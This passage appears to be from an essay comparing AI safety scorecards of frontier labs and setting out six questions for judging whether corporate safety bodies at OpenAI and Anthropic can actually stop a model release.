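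Fixed criteria reduce this problem, but assessors still have to decide what to count and whether a paragraph is worth 50% or 75%. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a website by Stein-Perlman (2025) that looks at companies' wider conduct, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the same twelve frameworks without scoring them, which leaves the weighing to the reader.

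The graders also have political views. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI, and one of its reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded a group that lobbies for regulation. Krueger called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement on the institute's website. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company that thinks such a ban would be a mistake may lose credit for saying so.

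That indicator is one of ten in the information sharing domain, so it can't explain the grades for governance or existential safety. People who study a danger for years also tend to form opinions about it, and a panel without opinions would probably know less. A strict panel would probably lower every company's grades, so the ranking should be more reliable than the grades.

SaferAI uses a different method and also ranks Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but this supports the index's ranking less than it seems to, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain. It also uses AI Lab Watch's records of safety research for existential safety. If either source missed something, the index may well have missed it too.

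Chinese companies are the hardest to compare with the others. Chinese law requires security assessments before some AI services launch, and regulators can suspend a service or fine its provider. A company under such rules has less reason to publish voluntary promises, and a government office may have the real authority over a release, so the institute gives its reviewers a summary of the rules. The rules don't justify publishing less about existential safety, because the institute found only speeches and non-binding guidance on that subject.

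Both scorecards are also out of date. The institute's evidence predates the Hugging Face attack, the release of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's stock market listing. SaferAI's study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company replaced in February 2026. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that the index is not a safety certificate, and the same is true of SaferAI's study.

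### Six questions about real authority

An outsider can ask six questions to judge whether a safety body has real authority. They are in order, because a bad answer to an early question makes good answers to later ones matter less. Most of the first four can be answered from public documents. The fifth can be answered only after a relevant event, and the answer to the sixth shows how much to infer from a lack of information about the fifth.

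1. Who appoints the members, and who can remove them? The answer should be in a charter, a prospectus or the safety framework. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already falls short here as a check on the chief executive, because he appoints it.

2. What does the body see, and when? A framework or contract should name the reports and set a minimum number of days before a launch. Dated board papers would show whether the reports arrived on time.

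3. What can it stop? The document that creates the body should list the decisions that need its consent, from starting a training run to releasing a model. A power to "review" or "oversee" is not a power to stop anything.

4. Who can overrule it or go around it? The override clause and the voting rules answer the first part. OpenAI's framework, for instance, makes its leadership responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". The second part takes more work, because managers can also go around a body by reclassifying a model, changing a threshold or getting the members replaced.

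5. Has it ever said no to someone who wanted to go ahead? The best evidence would be sworn testimony, minutes that emerge in a lawsuit, or a dated record of recommendations and decisions. A delay that managers wanted anyway doesn't count.

6. Could outsiders find out? Relevant documents include an outside assessor's contract, with its rules on publication, and the audit reports that Illinois will require from 2028. If outsiders couldn't have learned of a refusal, the absence of a known one shows very little.

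The table applies these questions to OpenAI's strongest safety body and its nearest equivalent at Anthropic, as of early December 2026.

| Question | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's trust and the directors it elects |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The OpenAI Foundation's board, most of whose members also sit on the company's board | Trustees choose their successors and elect four of seven directors, one of whom probably needs the founders' approval |
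| What does it see, and when? | Managers' evidence before a release, and some outside assessors' full findings; no public minimum notice | Briefings and regular risk reports; the trust can request an outside review; no known minimum notice before a release |
| What can it stop? | Any release; unclear for training and internal use | The trust can't stop a release itself; the board can by majority vote |
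| Who can overrule it? | No manager, on paper; the Foundation's full board possibly could | The founders and employees together, on one reading of the charter |
| Has it said no? | It has requested delays, according to its chair, but nobody is known to have resisted | No known case |
| Could outsiders find out? | Sometimes, mainly through court testimony | Sometimes, through outside reviews that Anthropic can redact |

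OpenAI's committee does better than Anthropic's trustees on the third question, and probably on the fourth. The trustees do better on one part of the first, since they have no financial stake in the company. The index gives Anthropic a B for governance and OpenAI a C, but most of its governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so the grades don't contradict the table. As a ranking of who can stop a dangerous model, the grades are probably in the wrong order.

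Both companies fall short on the fifth question. Organizations that publish scorecards could help by asking every company how many times each year its safety body objected and how many times managers went ahead anyway. Anthropic's risk reports already have a section that reviews past decisions, so Anthropic would only need to add a line. A company that reported no objections would have to explain why.
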